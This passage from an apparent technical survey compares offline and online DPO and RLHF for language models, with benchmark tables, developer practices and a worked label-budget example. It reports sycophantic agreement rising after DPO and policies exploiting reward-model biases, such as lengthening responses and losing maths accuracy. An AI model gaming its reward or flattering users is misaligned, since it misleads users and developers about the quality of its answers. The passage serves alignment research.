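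| Stored chosen responses | New data | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9% | 56.4% |
| Low quality | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 56.2% |

A small amount of new data raised chat scores by about five points when the stored responses were good, but by only two when they were poor. Doubling the amount brought no further improvement, and truthfulness fell slightly in the high-quality pool.

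Pan and colleagues also prove that if every rejected response comes from the current policy and the chosen ones stay fixed, DPO with a small β is almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. Early in training, the loss pushes all rejected responses down with about equal force. Because these responses are sampled from the policy itself, the downward pushes cancel out on average, leaving only the upward push on the chosen responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation. New rejected responses alone therefore cannot make a model much better than the stored chosen responses. Fully online DPO can improve the model further because its chosen responses improve with the policy.

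### What developers do

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral trains its small open models with fully online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses at a temperature of 0.7, and a reward model takes both as input and predicts the probability that people would prefer one over the other. The loss uses this probability instead of a hard label, so a 55% preference has little effect. Any response that falls into an endless loop automatically loses, which trains the policy against its own loops more directly than a stored pool of other models' responses could.

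Mistral reports that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did, but gives no figures. Mistral ran the same procedure on its reasoning models after reinforcement learning, hiding the model's reasoning from the judge. Chat scores rose substantially for the 14- and 8-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model gained little on public tests, although it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations.

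Mistral had reached a similar conclusion with a speech model. *Voxtral* (2025) reports that both offline and online DPO improved the model's responses, and that online DPO was more effective. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes using online DPO with the same kind of judge and stopping early when scores levelled off.

The Allen Institute for AI took the opposite approach with its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating a strong model's responses had stopped helping, but pairing them with much worse responses still gave a useful signal. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the stored data for one version consisted of 125,000 pairs with fixed roles for a large and a small Qwen model, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The paper also reports that the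 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and that training on only the judged pairs raised it less than training on only the fixed-role pairs.

Other teams can easily reuse stored pairs, but the result can depend on the model they train. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on one of the Olmo pools to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. This was not evidence that the pool was bad, because the same recipe had worked on an ordinary model and the problem disappeared when the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among the parts.

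### What a learned judge adds

Most online training relies on a learned judge, which has its own selection bias. If the judge's training pool lacked a response, such as D in the four-response example, the policy can generate that response thousands of times without correcting the judge's rating of it. The judge may also lack part of the input. Voxtral's judge, for example, receives a transcript of the user's speech, so it cannot assess whether a response suits the speaker's tone.

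The policy also learns to exploit biases in how its responses are scored. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured longer ones. Online training on chat alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together, with a program checking the mathematical answers, raised it to 57.3%.

New human judgements can keep the reward model up to date. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this with a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model and then a new policy. Combining the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones, though it also gave the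 reward model up to four times as much data. Restarting each policy from the original model was the safest choice, since policies that continued from a bad round often failed to recover. Most methods gained little after the third round, and policies still exploited the reward model somewhat after the fourth.

Sampling only from the current policy can also make training too narrow. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that a policy may stop producing some kinds of response before there is enough evidence about them, and proposes a bonus for responses that past data covers poorly. Lanchantin and colleagues saw the variety of next-token choices fall sharply during online training on mathematics, and adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent the drop.

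### Spending 3,000 labels

The clarifying-question example shows what a team gains by collecting a fixed number of labels over several rounds. The team can collect 3,000 labels in one batch on responses from the starting model, or collect three batches of 1,000 and update the model after each. For the second plan, the table assumes that the estimated value of a question is, by chance, one standard error too low after each of the first two batches. The last column uses all the labels collected so far.

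| Batch | Responses with a question | Informative pairs | Standard error of reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch of 3,000 | 1% | 59 | 0.29 |
| First of three | 1% | 20 | 0.51 |
| Second of three | 10.6% | 190 | 0.16 |
| Third of three | 41% | 483 | 0.09 |

If the final estimate is within one standard error of the truth, the single batch gives a model that asks a question between 26% and 87% of the time. Three batches narrow this to between 49% and 70%, around the ideal of 60%. A single batch would need about 35,000 labels to be as precise.

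Careful selection can recover part of this gain without a second round. If the starting model writes eight responses to each of 3,000 prompts, about 232 prompts will have responses both with and without a question. Judging pairs that contrast the two narrows the range to 42–76%, but only if the selection rule targets that difference.

The three-batch plan has two weaknesses. If the first batch has only 100 labels, there is a 14% chance that it contains no informative pairs. And if the model already asks a question 30% of the time, new rounds provide less information about this behavior. In that case, a single batch has 1,260 informative pairs, while three batches have only about 480, because after the first round the model asks a question in nearly every response. The loss hardly matters here, since either plan leads to a model that asks about 98% of the time, but it would matter if the first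 estimate were badly wrong.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared such plans at equal numbers of labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated people's choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The offline plan collected all its pairs from the starting model. A periodic plan switched to responses from a newly trained policy after every 25,600 labels, and an online plan updated the policy after every 64 labels. The most elaborate plan was also online, but it generated 16 responses per prompt and collected a label for the pair on which the predictions of 100 versions of its reward model differed most.

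All three alternatives did much better than the offline plan. The most elaborate one needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline result with 200,000. That tenfold reduction comes from new responses, better selection and a change to the training rule that stopped performance from collapsing, so it overstates the effect of new responses alone. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

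The periodic plan is the closest to what a team with human judges could do, but it takes more computing because it retrains the reward model and policy from scratch on all labels so far. With eight equal batches, it processes 36 batches' worth of data instead of eight. Human labels also take time to arrange, and Han and colleagues note that teams often choose all their pairs before sending any to annotators for this reason. If a vendor delivers weekly, three batches take at least three weeks plus the training time between them.
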